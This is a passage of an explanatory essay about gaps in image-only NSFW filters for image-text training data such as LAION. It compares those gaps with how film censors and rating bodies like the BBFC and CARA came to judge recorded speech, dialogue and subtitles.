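# Image-only NSFW filters and harmful text in image-text training data: lessons from film and broadcast classification

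## Image-text training data, content filters and film ratings

Image-text datasets are large collections of pictures paired with text that appeared beside them on the web. Developers use them to train software that searches, describes and generates images, and often screen them first for pornography and other unsafe material. Many screening programs examine only the picture, so an ordinary photograph can pass even if its caption describes sexual violence against women. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, found such captions beside inoffensive images when they manually reviewed samples from LAION-2B-en, a public collection of about 2.3 billion English image-text pairs.

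An image-only filter can correctly pass a harmless photograph paired with harmful text, because it never checks the text. Film censors faced a version of this problem in the late 1920s, when films gained recorded speech, and rating bodies today judge what characters say as well as what the camera shows. Whether dataset builders can learn from their experience depends on how similar the two cases are, which in turn depends on what the datasets contain and what a rating body does.

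### Where the pairs come from

An image-text pair is a training example made of an image and its accompanying text. Builders of older collections paid people to write the text, which kept the collections small. Microsoft's COCO, a standard one, has about 330,000 images. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) describes how, by 2021, several large projects had stopped commissioning captions and were collecting the text that already accompanied images on the web. This increased the size of collections to hundreds of millions of pairs, and then to billions.

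The best documented of these datasets is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues describe in *LAION-5B* (2022) how they built it from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that publishes a snapshot of about three billion public web pages roughly every month. Their software searched the code of those pages for images with alt-text, a description that a page's author can attach to an image. It sorted the text by language, downloaded each image from its original address, and discarded pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than five kilobytes of image. It then tested how well each image matched its text, which cut about 50 billion candidates to just under six billion. People played almost no part in the selection. Buschek and Thorp calculate in *Models All The Way Down* that one person looking at each image for one second,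 eight hours a day and five days a week, would need 781 years to see them all.

Alt-text exists for readers who cannot see the picture. Screen-reader software speaks it aloud to blind users, and a browser can show it when an image fails to load. It should therefore describe the image, and some of it does. But search engines also use alt-text. Google tells site owners that it is the most important attribute for providing information about an image, and advises them to write text that "uses keywords appropriately". On the same page, Google warns against keyword stuffing, with the example of a puppy photograph whose alt-text includes "pups", "puppies", a list of breeds and "cheap dogfood".

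Much of LAION-5B comes from sites where such motives are strong. Buschek and Thorp count 140 million pairs from the shop-building platform Shopify, whose sellers often write alt-text with their search ranking in mind. Another 155 million come from Pinterest, which generates the captions on its pages from alt-text, giving its users their own reason to write it. The slide-sharing site SlidePlayer accounts for 72 million, and it seems to fill in the alt-text automatically with words from the slides. A caption in the dataset is therefore text that a site owner published for the owner's own purposes, and it may not describe the picture.

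*A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) lists the alt attribute among the places where spammers put terms to get a page indexed by search engines. The terms may have nothing to do with the picture. This practice may partly explain why Birhane and colleagues found, in 2021, a whole category of seemingly benign images in LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B, whose text in many cases described the image but also carried obscene or offensive tags. The pattern is consistent with keyword stuffing but does not prove it.

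Web accessibility surveys give some idea of how often the text attached to an image fails to describe it. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, ran an automated checker over the home pages of a million leading websites and found that 18.5% of the images had no alt-text. Of the images that had alt-text, 13.4% had text that was questionable or repetitive, such as a file name or the word "image". Little had changed a year later, when Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* put the share of images with missing, repetitive or questionable alt-text at more than one in four. These are the home pages of popular sites, so the rest of the web is probably worse. The checker looks for missing or useless text and would not flag a fluent, hateful sentence, so these figures show how common low-quality captions are but not how common harmful ones are.

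### Matching scores, harm scores and thresholds

The matching test in LAION's pipeline used CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers and a text into another list of the same length, in such a way that the two are comparable. Its developers trained it on image-text pairs, adjusting it until an image and its own caption produced more similar lists than an image and somebody else's caption. The usual measure of similarity between an image list $u$ and a text list $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

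$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the bottom divides out the lists' overall size. The highest possible value is 1, but real pairs score far lower, and only 22,645 images in LAION-5B score above 0.5. Schuhmann and colleagues kept English pairs that scored at least 0.28 and pairs in other languages that scored at least 0.26.

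Where a threshold like this is set matters a great deal because so many pairs score close to it. Buschek and Thorp calculated that raising LAION's thresholds by 0.01 would have removed more than 937 million pairs, about 16% of the dataset.

The matching test measures only how well text and image go together, according to CLIP, not whether the text is abusive. Birhane and colleagues tried it on a well-known portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, while one calling her "a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31. LAION-400M used a threshold of 0.3, so it would have rejected the accurate caption and accepted the demeaning one. They wrote these captions to make a point, and one portrait can't establish how often this happens in real data, but the example shows that an offensive caption can match well. The same presumably holds for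 a caption that describes its picture correctly and then adds a string of obscene search terms.

Screening for harm needs a different sort of score. A classifier is a program trained on examples that people have labelled. Given something new, it returns a number between 0 and 1 for each kind of content it covers. Someone then has to choose the threshold above which the number counts as a positive. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) prints several real captions with their scores from a hate-speech classifier. One caption, for a T-shirt with the slogan "shut up and be a don like nancy", received these scores:

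| Kind of speech | Score | Positive at 0.35? | Positive at 0.5? | Positive at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.395 | yes | no | no |
| Targeted | 0.559 | yes | yes | no |
| Aggressive | 0.128 | no | no | no |

The audit usually used a threshold of 0.5; 0.35 and 0.6 are included for comparison. At 0.5, the T-shirt slogan counts as speech targeted at someone but not as hateful speech. At 0.35 it would count as both, and at 0.6 as neither. The score of 0.559 does not mean that the slogan is 55.9% abusive. Another caption on the list, which begs the reader to tell a man to burn his trousers, scored 0.517 for aggression, and most people would call that a false alarm.

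An NSFW filter is a classifier that scores content as "not safe for work", which usually means sexually explicit, so that people can tag or remove it. An image-only filter scores the image without using the accompanying text. LAION's own filter is of this type, with a recommended threshold of 0.5. Because the caption doesn't affect the score, an innocent photograph with a harmful caption, as in the T-shirt example, gets the same score as it would with a harmless caption. A more cautious threshold hardly helps, since one low enough to remove that pair would also remove innocent photographs in general.

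Image-only screening is common but not technically necessary. *DataComp* (2023), for example, describes a collection whose makers ran a toxicity classifier over the captions as well as an NSFW classifier over the images.

### Which models learn from the pairs

A nasty caption can matter even when the picture is harmless, because a model trained on image-text pairs learns from both. Matching models like CLIP learn which words belong with which images. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which its developers trained on parts of LAION-5B, learn to produce a picture from a caption, much as they will later produce one from a user's request. Vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text about it, may learn from captions what text to produce. Schuhmann and colleagues mention two early ones that used LAION data, BLIP and MAGMA. How much damage a rare bad caption does is an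 empirical question, and the answer may differ among these three types of model.

LAION data is still in use. After Stanford researchers reported in December 2023 that the original release contained child sexual abuse images, LAION withdrew it and later issued a vetted version. *MONET* (2026) presents a new text-to-image dataset that draws on LAION-2B-en but uses only the pairs that also appear in the vetted version. Its makers then ran three NSFW detectors over their pooled images and removed another 1.19 million.

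### What a film rating body does

A rating body examines a finished work, assigns it to an age category, and gives reasons. The United Kingdom's rating body is the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), whose categories run from U (universal) to 18, with a separate R18 category for explicit sex works. According to the BBFC's *What is classification*, at least two of its Compliance Officers usually watch a film intended for cinemas, and a manager approves their recommendation in most cases. Borderline films go to more senior people, including the President if necessary. One person normally watches a DVD or streaming title. In 2025 the BBFC classified 1,315 cinema films, a record, and gave 45% of them a 15 and only 4% an 18.

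The officers work from published guidelines. The BBFC's *Our new Classification Guidelines. Shaped by you* explains that the current set took effect on 1 May 2024, after the board consulted 12,000 people. The guidelines cover issues including violence, sex, nudity and drugs, as well as language and discrimination, which often appear only in the dialogue. The BBFC's *A Guide to Violence* treats violence as largely visual, but verbal descriptions of violence can also raise a rating. The board publishes its reasons for a rating as content advice, made up of short descriptors such as "strong language".

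The BBFC has recently begun using software for part of this work. To rate the whole HBO Max catalogue before the service's British launch in March 2026, it built an AI tool that marked violence, nudity or bad language for a person to review, and officers still decided every rating. The BBFC says the work took six months and would otherwise have needed about 1,570 officer working days.

Classification tells the audience what to expect without changing the work, whereas cutting alters it. Film Stories' *The annual BBFC report* describes a 2022 case in which the board gave the children's cartoon *Tad the Lost Explorer and the Curse of the Mummy* a PG for mild bad language. Paramount removed one word, "crap", and got the U it wanted. None of the film's images were at issue. Refusal goes further than cutting, because the body declines to give the work any category. In Britain, a refused title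 cannot legally be sold on disc, because legislation of 1984 made classification compulsory for such videos.

Dataset builders have similar options, though they seldom describe them in these terms. LAION attached an NSFW score to each pair and left the decision to users, which resembles classification. *MONET* deleted the images that its detectors flagged, which resembles refusal. Removing or rewriting the caption while keeping the photograph would resemble Paramount's cut.

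### The question and the evidence for it

Here, a channel is any of the separate streams that carry a work's content, such as picture, speech and subtitles in a film, or image and caption in an image-text pair. Residual harm is the harmful content that remains in a film or dataset after a censor or filter has acted. It can remain because a check missed something in the channel it covers, as when an explicit image gets a low score, or because nobody checked the channel that contains it. A better image classifier reduces the misses but does not remove harmful text from unchecked captions.

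How much harm remains in films and in training data when only the pictures are checked? And does the case for checking every channel of a film also apply to image-text pairs, which are used to train a model rather than shown to an audience?

The evidence for the datasets is fairly direct, because researchers can run a text classifier over the captions of images that passed the filter and count the positives. The evidence that pictures alone are not enough to classify a film is less direct. It comes from court rulings on whether a censor's powers covered recorded speech, the working rules of rating bodies, and counts of what films contain. It does not come from a single experiment in which one panel rated films with the sound off and the subtitles hidden and a second panel rated the same films whole. The rulings and rules show what institutions decided to examine, which is good evidence that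 they thought the words mattered but weaker evidence of how much harm the words did. There also seems to be no published study comparing film classification with dataset filtering. The comparison therefore relies on two separate bodies of evidence and can be no stronger than the similarity between them.

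## Film censors and the arrival of recorded speech, 1926 to 1930

Silent films used printed cards between shots to give the characters' dialogue and explain the plot. The trade called these cards titles or subtitles, although they filled the screen and, unlike most modern subtitles, did not accompany speech. Censors read them along with everything else. T. P. O'Connor, who became president of the British Board of Film Censors (the BBFC's original name) in 1916, summed up its policy for a public inquiry as 43 grounds for deletion. The first entry in his list, reproduced in the University of Westminster's centenary exhibition on the board, *Classified* (2012), is "Indecorous, ambiguous and irreverent titles and subtitles".

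American censors also reviewed the text in silent films. According to *The Voice Squad*, a historical chapter on the coming of the talkies, seven states and several major cities had censorship boards in the 1920s. The *Year book of motion pictures* (1925) prints the rules of two state boards. Ohio's board wanted no salacious titles or subtitles. Pennsylvania's board would reject profane language in a subtitle, and might reject a subtitle that merely described childbirth. Chicago's censors ordered the removal of a suicide scene and the line "Pour that in her glass, do you understand?" from a 1916 drama, *The Conspiracy*.

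Such corrections were easy to make. *Sound motion pictures* (1929), a book on the new technology, explains that a distributor could cut a scene, rewrite or drop a title, or add one to cover a gap in the story. Pictures and words ran on one strip of film, so a board that watched the strip examined the whole work, apart from any music the theatre supplied.

Talking pictures moved words from printed title cards to sound recordings. In 1928 J. L. Clifton, who ran Ohio's film censorship, noted that some films now arrived with no printed titles, only records of spoken ones. The censors had always checked words, and nobody had decided that they should stop. But their legal powers dated from a time when the words were on the film, and it was unclear whether those powers covered a recording.

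### Why cutting the picture did not cut the speech

In a 1928 ruling, Judge McDevitt of the Philadelphia Court of Common Pleas described the two main sound systems. Vitaphone put the sound on a disc, much like a phonograph record, and a single motor drove both the turntable and the projector to keep them synchronized. Movietone put the sound on the film itself, as lines of varying density. An attachment on the projector turned the lines back into speech or music, and a cinema without one could show the same print silent. By then, about 300 of the country's roughly 20,000 cinemas had sound equipment.

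Both systems made cutting awkward. If a board ordered a thirty-second scene removed from a Vitaphone film and the distributor cut it out and joined the ends, the picture would run thirty seconds ahead of the disc for the rest of the reel. Replacing the scene with blank film would keep picture and sound synchronized, but the audience would still hear the scene. Only a new disc would fix both problems. When Chicago demanded cuts in four reels of *Don Juan* in 1926, Warner Bros. rerecorded the sound for about forty minutes of film.

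Movietone recorded the sound on the same strip as the picture, but not beside the frames it belonged to. Motion Picture Classic's *How Free Is Speech?* (1930) reported that the sound track ran fourteen and a half inches ahead of the image, or about four-fifths of a second at the standard sound-film speed of 18 inches a second. Anyone who cut out a scene at its first and last frames would therefore leave a little of its speech in the film and remove a little from the scene next to it.

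The best-known case of speech continuing after its picture was censored is *The Wild Party*, a 1929 film starring Clara Bow. In April of that year, the Ohio board ordered a cut while the film was playing at the Allen theatre in Cleveland. The sound was on disc, and The Film Daily (1929), a trade newspaper, reported that the characters "talked on while the screen went blank". According to *The Voice Squad*, the local office of Paramount, the film's distributor, had replaced the censored pictures with black film as an act of resistance. That may be right, but the newspaper's short report mentions only the type of sound system and gives no motive. Blank film was also the obvious way to keep the picture synchronized with the disc, so Paramount may have used it only for that reason.

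Whatever the motive, the audience could hardly miss that something had been removed. *The Voice Squad* observes that censorship had mostly been invisible until sound made the interruptions obvious. A harmful caption in a training set gives no such visible sign. The problem also lies in a different channel, since the Ohio censors objected to the picture and left the words, whereas an image-only filter passes a harmless picture without checking the words. The Pennsylvania courts dealt with a situation closer to the filter's.

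### The Fox and Vitagraph cases

Pennsylvania's act of 15 May 1915 required the state's board of censors to examine "all films, reels, or views" before anyone showed them there. The board was to approve those that were "moral and proper" and disapprove those that were sacrilegious, obscene, indecent or immoral, or that tended in its judgement to corrupt morals. The act defined a film as "what is usually known as a motion picture film" and did not mention speech.

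For about eighteen months the board left recorded sound alone. In April 1928 it told the Fox Film Corporation to submit any language that accompanied a film, and it added a question about this to the application form. Fox applied for approval of *She's Still My Baby*, in which an actor sang at a piano. It admitted on the form that the film had sound but refused, on its lawyers' advice, to supply the words. Vitagraph, which used the disc system, likewise refused to supply the words for *Polly Moran, the Movie Chatterbox*. The board had found nothing indecent in either film but rejected both, saying that it could not judge them without knowing the words.

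Both companies appealed to the Court of Common Pleas in Philadelphia, where two judges gave opposite answers.

McDevitt ruled for Fox. He reasoned that the board had only the powers the act gave it, and that the act covered films. The legislature could have mentioned speech separately from pictures had it wanted to. In 1915 it had expressly added posters and banners to the board's remit, which would have been unnecessary if the board already controlled everything connected with a showing. And a type of film that only 300 theatres could play was hardly what people "usually" meant by a motion picture. McDevitt also worried that the board's power would have no clear limit. If it could demand the words of a song, it could demand an advance text of a speech by President Coolidge, or of an explorer's live talk beside a travel film. In the meantime, indecent shows could still be punished under other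 laws.

Everyone agreed that the board could censor printed titles, which McDevitt called an integral part of the film. On his reading, a censor could therefore strike out a printed line but not the same line in recorded speech. He accepted that it might be desirable to censor both, but said that was for the legislature to decide.

Judge Martin, who heard Vitagraph's appeal, thought that distinction would defeat the act's purpose. A company whose film was rejected for its printed titles could remove them, get the harmless pictures approved, and then play the same words from a disc in the theatre. He dismissed the appeal in June 1928.

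The state supreme court settled the matter in the censors' favour in the Fox case, decided on 4 February 1929. Justice Frazer (1929) relied mainly on the wording of the act, which covered "all" films without distinguishing between kinds, and Fox had recorded its song on a film. It did not matter that Movietone did not exist in 1915, when the act was passed, because a law written in general terms also covers later inventions that fit those terms. The court had reasoned the same way about whether an 1889 tax law covered taxicab companies.

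This argument did not work against Vitagraph, whose words were recorded on a disc rather than on film. So in *Vitagraph, Inc.'s, Application*, Frazer relied on the law's purpose instead of its wording. He reasoned that audiences heard the actor speak as his lips moved, whichever machine produced the sound, and that other machines would no doubt follow. The censors needed to know what the audience would hear. Frazer wrote that the views in a film might be "wholly excellent" while its spoken parts were exactly what the law forbade.

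Frazer concluded that a board may disapprove a whole work when the applicant withholds part of it. Because the board could not examine the picture "in its entirety", it had no alternative but to disapprove it, and had done no more than its duty. It did not have to show that the missing words were bad, and nothing in either opinion suggests that they were. Under this rule, the person who conceals material bears the consequences, and the rule could apply just as well to a dataset with unexamined captions.

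According to Teach PA History's *Disapproved*, the Pennsylvania board later required a script with every film and, for foreign films, also a notarised statement that the translation was accurate.

### New York, Ohio and Kansas

New York's censors acted at about the same time as Pennsylvania's. In May 1928 their director, James Wingate, asked the legislature for $5,000 to buy sound equipment so that his staff could check dialogue. From *The Lights of New York* onwards, producers had to submit a synopsis and a transcript of the dialogue.

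The board also protected itself against sound added later. When it licensed the silent version of *Sal of Singapore* in 1929, it stamped the licence with a condition that approval would lapse if anyone showed the film with recorded sound or a live speaker. Pathé, the distributor, briefly obtained a court order against the censors. Its lawyers argued that the same condition would allow a board to prohibit an illustrated lecture, but the board won in the end. The stamp's wording was unusually exact because it stated which version the board had examined and limited the approval to that version.

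In Ohio, Clifton asked the state's attorney general whether he could censor speech, since some companies were supplying their dialogue only under protest. Clifton thought spoken words had essentially the same effect as printed ones. Turner (1928), the attorney general, agreed. His opinion of 11 June gave the board the right to remove objectionable matter "either seen or heard", to require sheets setting out everything spoken or sung, and to buy the equipment to play the recordings. He noted that some sounds were of such a "vagrant and indescribable character" that nobody could write them down, so the censors would have to listen to those.

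Fox tried to embarrass the Ohio board by refusing to submit a sound newsreel of Herbert Hoover accepting the Republican presidential nomination. A ban would have given Fox good publicity, but the board passed the film unseen, citing its "special nature".

It is unclear how firmly Turner's opinion held. The Film Daily's *Text of Decision Giving Ohio Right to Censor Sound Films* (1928) printed it at length in July, but nine months later the same newspaper's report on *The Wild Party* stated that Ohio's censors had no power over dialogue. In 1930 Motion Picture Classic said the question was still open and that the legislature had rejected an amendment to cover dialogue. An attorney general's opinion is legal advice and does not bind a court, which may explain the confusion, and may also explain why the censors cut pictures from *The Wild Party* but not its dialogue. A later Ohio Attorney General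 called it "manifestly absurd" to suppose that the law covered a film's pictures but not the dialogue on its sound track.

In Kansas, by contrast, the attorney general ruled that the state's board had exceeded its authority by censoring dialogue. The ruling concerned the law as it then stood. A later Kansas statute, quoted in The Film Daily's *Censor Boards* (1945), expressly covers subtitles, spoken dialogue, songs and "other words or sounds". McDevitt's approach of leaving the matter to the legislature therefore led Kansas to much the same result as Frazer's had in Pennsylvania, but after a gap.

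### Objections on cost and free speech

The film industry disliked all this, partly because of the cost. According to *Sound motion pictures*, a cut in a talking scene could mean recalling the cast, rebuilding the set and spending many thousands of dollars to satisfy one state. Some censors ordered changes as if recorded dialogue could be edited like written text. *Motion Picture Classic* reports that a Pennsylvania censor told a studio to change the line "Do you think this bed is big enough for two?" to "Another pillow?" Sometimes the censors removed a conversation and covered the gap with a printed title, as MacCulloch (1930) describes in the same magazine.

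Outright bans were rare. New York's board rejected eight of the 2,543 films it viewed in the year to June 1929. Studios made many of the changes earlier, softening scripts in anticipation of the censors' objections. MacCulloch cites the film of *Anna Christie*, Eugene O'Neill's waterfront play, which softened the heroine's language to "Oh, darn!"

The free-speech objection also rested mainly on the comparison with theatre, where actors had spoken the same lines for years without asking a state board. Harry Warner, president of Vitaphone, said that his parents had left Poland to escape censorship and that he now had to fight it in America. But in 1915 the US Supreme Court had upheld Ohio's censorship act in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission*, on the ground that showing films was "a business pure and simple" and not part of the press. That ruling stood until 1952, according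 to Pondillo's *Mutual Film Corp. v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (2009). The objectors had more success with newsreels, which Pennsylvania exempted from censorship in 1929, resolving McDevitt's worry about President Coolidge. By 1939 only New York and Kansas had done the same, according to *Censorship of Motion Pictures*, a comment published that year in the *Yale Law Journal*.

Defenders of censorship could point to the size of film audiences. MacCulloch guessed that at most 700,000 people had seen *Anna Christie* on stage and that five or six million would see the film. The critic Gilbert Seldes, a liberal on most such questions, thought opponents of the censors should stop treating a film like a book read alone and should propose a plan of their own.

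### George Jean Nathan's double standard

George Jean Nathan, theatre critic of the *American Mercury*, thought the censors held speech to a stricter standard than pictures. In September 1929 he wrote that Clara Bow could display her anatomy on screen to great profit, but that the censors would intervene "the moment Clara opens her mouth" and says something saucy. He predicted that talking films would have to be cleaner than silent ones and would therefore make less money.

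Nathan despised the talkies and counted nothing, so his account is a biased impression. The Production Code gives it some support. The producers' association adopted the Code in March 1930 as a set of rules by which the studios promised to censor themselves. It dealt with obscenity in a single sentence but gave a long list of banned expressions, including "lousy", "nerts" and jokes about travelling salesmen. The list may be long because forbidden words are much easier to write down than forbidden poses, rather than because anyone thought words worse than pictures.

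Other evidence counts against his theory. The producers who negotiated the Code expected sound to give them more freedom, because actors could now "speak delicately and exactly" about things that a silent film could not show. For a few years they were largely right. Mae West's dialogue of 1932 and 1933 stunned the censors but still reached the screen. The cut in *The Wild Party* hardly fits his theory either, since it removed Clara Bow's image but left her speech.

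The producers' own system had the opposite weakness to an image-only filter. Its reviewers approved scripts before they saw the films, so a studio could keep the words clean and put the offensive material in the picture. The first scene of *Morocco* (1930) includes dialogue that is harmless on paper. Gary Cooper gestures silently to a prostitute, an officer asks what he is doing with those fingers, and he replies, "Nothin'—yet."

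### Public morals and harm

The boards wanted the dialogue because it might be immoral, and they did not have to show that it had injured anyone. Frazer thought that "no one will question" a legislature's right to prevent offences against public morals. The grounds for deletion show how broadly censors could define such offences. O'Connor's list covered relations between capital and labour and any reference to controversial politics. Pennsylvania's censors objected to baby clothes because they hinted at a coming birth, and in Kansas an actor could not thumb his nose.

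*Censorship of Motion Pictures* notes that even boards working under identical standards rarely made the same deletions. It cites an informal survey by the producers' association in which a majority of the state boards agreed on only a small percentage of the cuts. The producers had an interest in that result, but if the boards had been detecting some definite harm in the films, their cuts would probably have overlapped more.

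Large-scale research into the effects of films was only just beginning. *The Voice Squad* mentions the studies of films and children sponsored by the Payne Fund, an American foundation, but these came out from 1933, too late to have guided the decisions described here. MacCulloch, half joking, compared prison populations and found 146.7 prisoners per 100,000 people in Kansas, which censored films, and 71.9 in neighbouring Nebraska, which did not. The comparison doesn't show how films affect people, since the two states differed in other ways and Kansas may simply have locked up more of its offenders. In 1956 a court struck down Pennsylvania's act of 1915 on a separate point, the vagueness of its standards for rejecting a film, according to the later case of *William Goldman Theatres, Inc. v. Dana*.

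## How rating bodies judge speech and subtitles, and what a picture-only check would miss

The boards of the 1920s could object to almost any line they found immoral. Today's rating bodies publish rules on words, and the BBFC's detailed rules cover foreign dialogue, acronyms and partly bleeped words.

### Bad language

In its guide to language, the BBFC grades bad language in five strengths, from very mild to very strong. "Butt" and "hell" can pass at U, "crap" needs at least a PG, the f-word is strong and the c-word is very strong. Discrimination is a separate issue, for which the BBFC has a separate guide, so a racist remark can raise a film's rating even if it contains no swearing. The two sets of limits look like this:

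| Category | Bad language | Discriminatory language and behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| U | Very mild, and not frequent | Unlikely to pass unless the work clearly disapproves of it |
| PG | Mild only | The work should clearly disapprove; context, such as a historical setting, may justify some of it |
| 12A/12 | Moderate; strong language may pass, depending on context and frequency | The work as a whole must not endorse it |
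| 15 | Strong; very strong language may pass, depending on context and frequency | The work as a whole must not endorse it |
| 18 | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, though the board may refuse a work that promotes discrimination |

The 12A category applies in cinemas and admits younger children with an adult. Its equivalent on video is 12.

If viewers can still identify a word behind a bleep or a piece of wordplay, the BBFC rates the work as though a character had spoken the word in full. It does the same with familiar acronyms such as "WTF". In *Sonic the Hedgehog 2* (2022) a character says "a-hole" rather than the full word, but this still counted towards the film's PG. Participants in the board's 2021 research had said that audiences usually recognise the word anyway, so the offence can be much the same. (The film would have been a PG anyway, because it also contains "crap", the word that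 Paramount cut from its *Tad* cartoon to get a U.) Justice Frazer's 1929 ruling on recorded speech concerned what the audience would hear. The BBFC's rule also covers words that the audience understands without quite hearing them.

Compliance Officers start with the strength of a word, but they also consider who says it, to whom, in what tone and how often. They judge frequency against the length of the work, so a television episode rated 12 is allowed fewer f-words than a feature film with the same rating.

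In February 2020, the BBFC gave *Moffie* an 18 because of its language. The film is a drama about a young gay man doing compulsory service in the South African army under apartheid. It includes racist behaviour, homophobia and a suicide, all of which the board thought would fit within a 15. But a brutal drill sergeant uses the c-word ten times, always to degrade frightened young conscripts. Very strong language should be infrequent at 15, and the board takes a stricter view of aggressive uses directed at a person. Its only content advice for the film was "very strong language".

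With the sound off and the subtitles hidden, those scenes would show a sergeant shouting at recruits, as many films with lower ratings do, and nothing in the picture would explain the 18 rating. The picture alone might not even justify the 15, since some of the racism and homophobia is presumably verbal too.

The BBFC rated *Gemini Man* (2019) 12A for its violence, and a word that would usually require a 15 did not raise the rating. The film's characters use the acronym "AMF" when they talk about killing someone, which the board counted as implied strong language and could allow at 12A. A newcomer then asks what the letters stand for and is told, "Adios, motherf---er." The BBFC kept the film at 12A because a character says the word once, quietly, as an explanation, and threatens nobody. When the board tested this decision on members of the public in 2021, they supported it, but wanted such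 exceptions to remain rare and thought that angry, sexual or repeated uses should still get a 15.

Frequency can also matter less than tone. *23 Walks*, a romance between two older people, has seven uses of the f-word, more than the board normally permits at 12A. Five come in one slightly comic scene in which a man hits a bush with a branch and swears at himself, and another is whispered. The board still passed the film at 12A, partly because teenagers seemed unlikely to copy the speakers. A program that only counted strong words would put the film much closer to *Moffie*, which has ten, than to *Gemini Man*.

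The BBFC selected these films to explain its rules, so they don't show how often dialogue decides a rating. They do show how much the rules leave to judgement, since two officers could reasonably disagree about whether a line is comic or how aggressive a speaker sounds.

### Discrimination and its context

The main question in rating discrimination is whether the work criticises it. *Hidden Figures* follows three Black women who work at NASA during segregation, and characters use the terms "coloured" and "negro". The BBFC still gave it a PG. The film condemns the derogatory uses, and its historical setting explains the others. In one scene, a manager desegregates the toilets after he learns how far one of the women has to walk to use one.

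The criticism can be implicit. In *Close*, a Belgian film about two boys whose classmates bully them, a pupil uses a homophobic slur, and the boy who failed to challenge the bullies later feels guilty. The BBFC treated that guilt as implicit criticism and gave the film a 12A. But disapproval does not always lead to a lower rating. *A Fantastic Woman* is sympathetic to its transgender heroine throughout, yet it got a 15 because her dead partner's relatives abuse and assault her in a long scene that combines slurs with threats of further violence. The modern setting also contributed to the higher rating, since it gave viewers no historical distance.

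An officer may therefore need to watch the whole film before deciding how to treat one slur. A list of forbidden words would flag *Hidden Figures* but miss a hateful speech that used polite words.

The board relies on public opinion here too, though sometimes on a small sample. Rolling Stone UK's *BBFC tightens up rules on racist language in films* describes research in which 70 people discussed clips from films ranging from *Breakfast at Tiffany's* to *Selma*. The N-word provoked the strongest reaction. The researchers deliberately over-represented people who had direct experience of discrimination. That makes sense for a study of how such language affects the people it targets, but the results don't represent the British public as a whole.

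The AI tool that the BBFC used on the HBO Max catalogue checks more than pictures. When the BBFC announced a demonstration of the tool in 2023, during its development, it described the tool as "multimodal", meaning that it processes more than one kind of input. The officers still weigh the context.

### Subtitles, dubbing and new versions

When a work is not in English, the BBFC rates the bad language in its subtitles, but it treats foreign words that many English speakers know like their English equivalents. Its entry for *The Old Gun*, a 1975 war film, lists "scheisse" next to "bastard" among the milder terms.

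Under this rule, the same film can receive a different rating with different subtitles, because a translator can choose a stronger or weaker word. That may have happened in April 2026, when the board gave a 15 to *The Shoot*, a family adventure made in 1964, for very strong language. According to Melon Farmers' *BBFC News* (2026), a page on a hobby website hostile to censorship, publicity for the new Blu-ray suggested that the distributor, Eureka, had made new subtitles. The page suggests that the c-word came from those subtitles, perhaps through an unchecked AI translation. It also lists two other possible explanations, that the BBFC used AI itself or that an examiner misheard. These explanations are guesses, but the board based the 15 on words, so the same pictures with milder subtitles would presumably have received a lower rating.

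Under Australian law, modifying a classified film generally makes it unclassified again, according to Australian Classification, the government's classification service. Its *Modifications of films* lists exemptions that took effect in January 2018. A distributor can change the format, adjust the colour or sound levels, or remove footage or audio, and keep the old rating as long as the change is unlikely to affect it. A distributor who adds footage or audio must submit the film again.

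The distinction between adding and removing footage is sensible because new footage may contain anything, while a cut usually only takes content away. It isn't foolproof, though, since cutting the scene in *Hidden Figures* in which the manager changes the rule would leave the film with less criticism of segregation. That is presumably why the exemption applies only to changes unlikely to alter the rating.

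On a plain reading, a dubbed soundtrack is added audio and would need a new classification. It is less clear whether subtitles would, since they are neither footage nor audio. The 2018 exemptions include neither dubbing nor subtitles, and how translations are treated depends on the other exemptions in the legislation. New York's censors dealt with a similar problem in 1929, when they licensed the silent version of *Sal of Singapore* on condition that nobody added speech.

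### Film and television ratings in the United States

The Classification and Rating Administration (CARA) rates films in the United States. Its *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) describe its purpose as informing parents. The head of the film studios' association appoints CARA's chairperson with the agreement of the cinema owners' association.

Its best-known rule on words is close to a simple count. *Know the Ratings*, The TV Boss' guide for parents, explains that one use of a "harsher sexually-derived" word as an expletive means at least a PG-13, which cautions parents of children under 13. More than one requires an R, which restricts admission for under-17s. In practice the rule is flexible, as CARA's own notes on language allow one f-word at PG-13 and "possibly one or two more", though they add that this is not the norm. The seven f-words in *23 Walks* would presumably have meant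 an R.

Raters consider a word's meaning as well as how many times it appears. NBC Los Angeles reported that a PG-13 film can now include the word at issue in *Gemini Man* once. CARA used to regard it as sexual, but its chair, Kelly McMahon, explained that people now use it mostly as an expletive. An especially coarse word used in a sexual sense still results in an R rating.

The American rule gives particular words more weight than the subject of a conversation. Two expletives can restrict a film, but a frank discussion of a mature theme cannot by itself take it above PG-13. Depictions of activities related to the theme can. CARA also mentions racial, ethnic and homophobic slurs in its notes on language, whereas the BBFC would consider them under discrimination.

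American television has a different system, which adds letters to an age rating. Kaiser Family Foundation's *Parents, Children and the Television Ratings System* lists them as V for violence, S for sexual content, L for language, D for suggestive dialogue and FV for fantasy violence in children's programmes. Two of the five concern words. L covers coarse words on any subject, while D covers sexual talk even when the wording is polite. A list of swear words would miss some of that talk, such as a character's remark that she and her husband "did it on the couch".

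### How much sexual content was only talk

The BBFC's cases show that words can decide a rating, but measuring how much a picture-only check would miss requires a count across many programmes. The most useful count is in *Sex on TV 2005* (Kunkel, Eyal and colleagues, 2005), the fourth in a series of reports on American television. The report is more than twenty years old and predates streaming, so its figures describe the broadcasting of that time.

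The researchers randomly selected half-hour slots on ten channels between October 2004 and April 2005 until they had a full week of programming for each. They left out daily news, sport and children's programmes. This produced a representative sample of 959 programmes, and separate samples of prime-time shows and teenagers' favourites brought the total to 1,154. Seventeen trained students coded the programmes, with one student watching each. When all of them coded the same test programmes, they agreed closely 89% of the time on which scenes contained sexual content.

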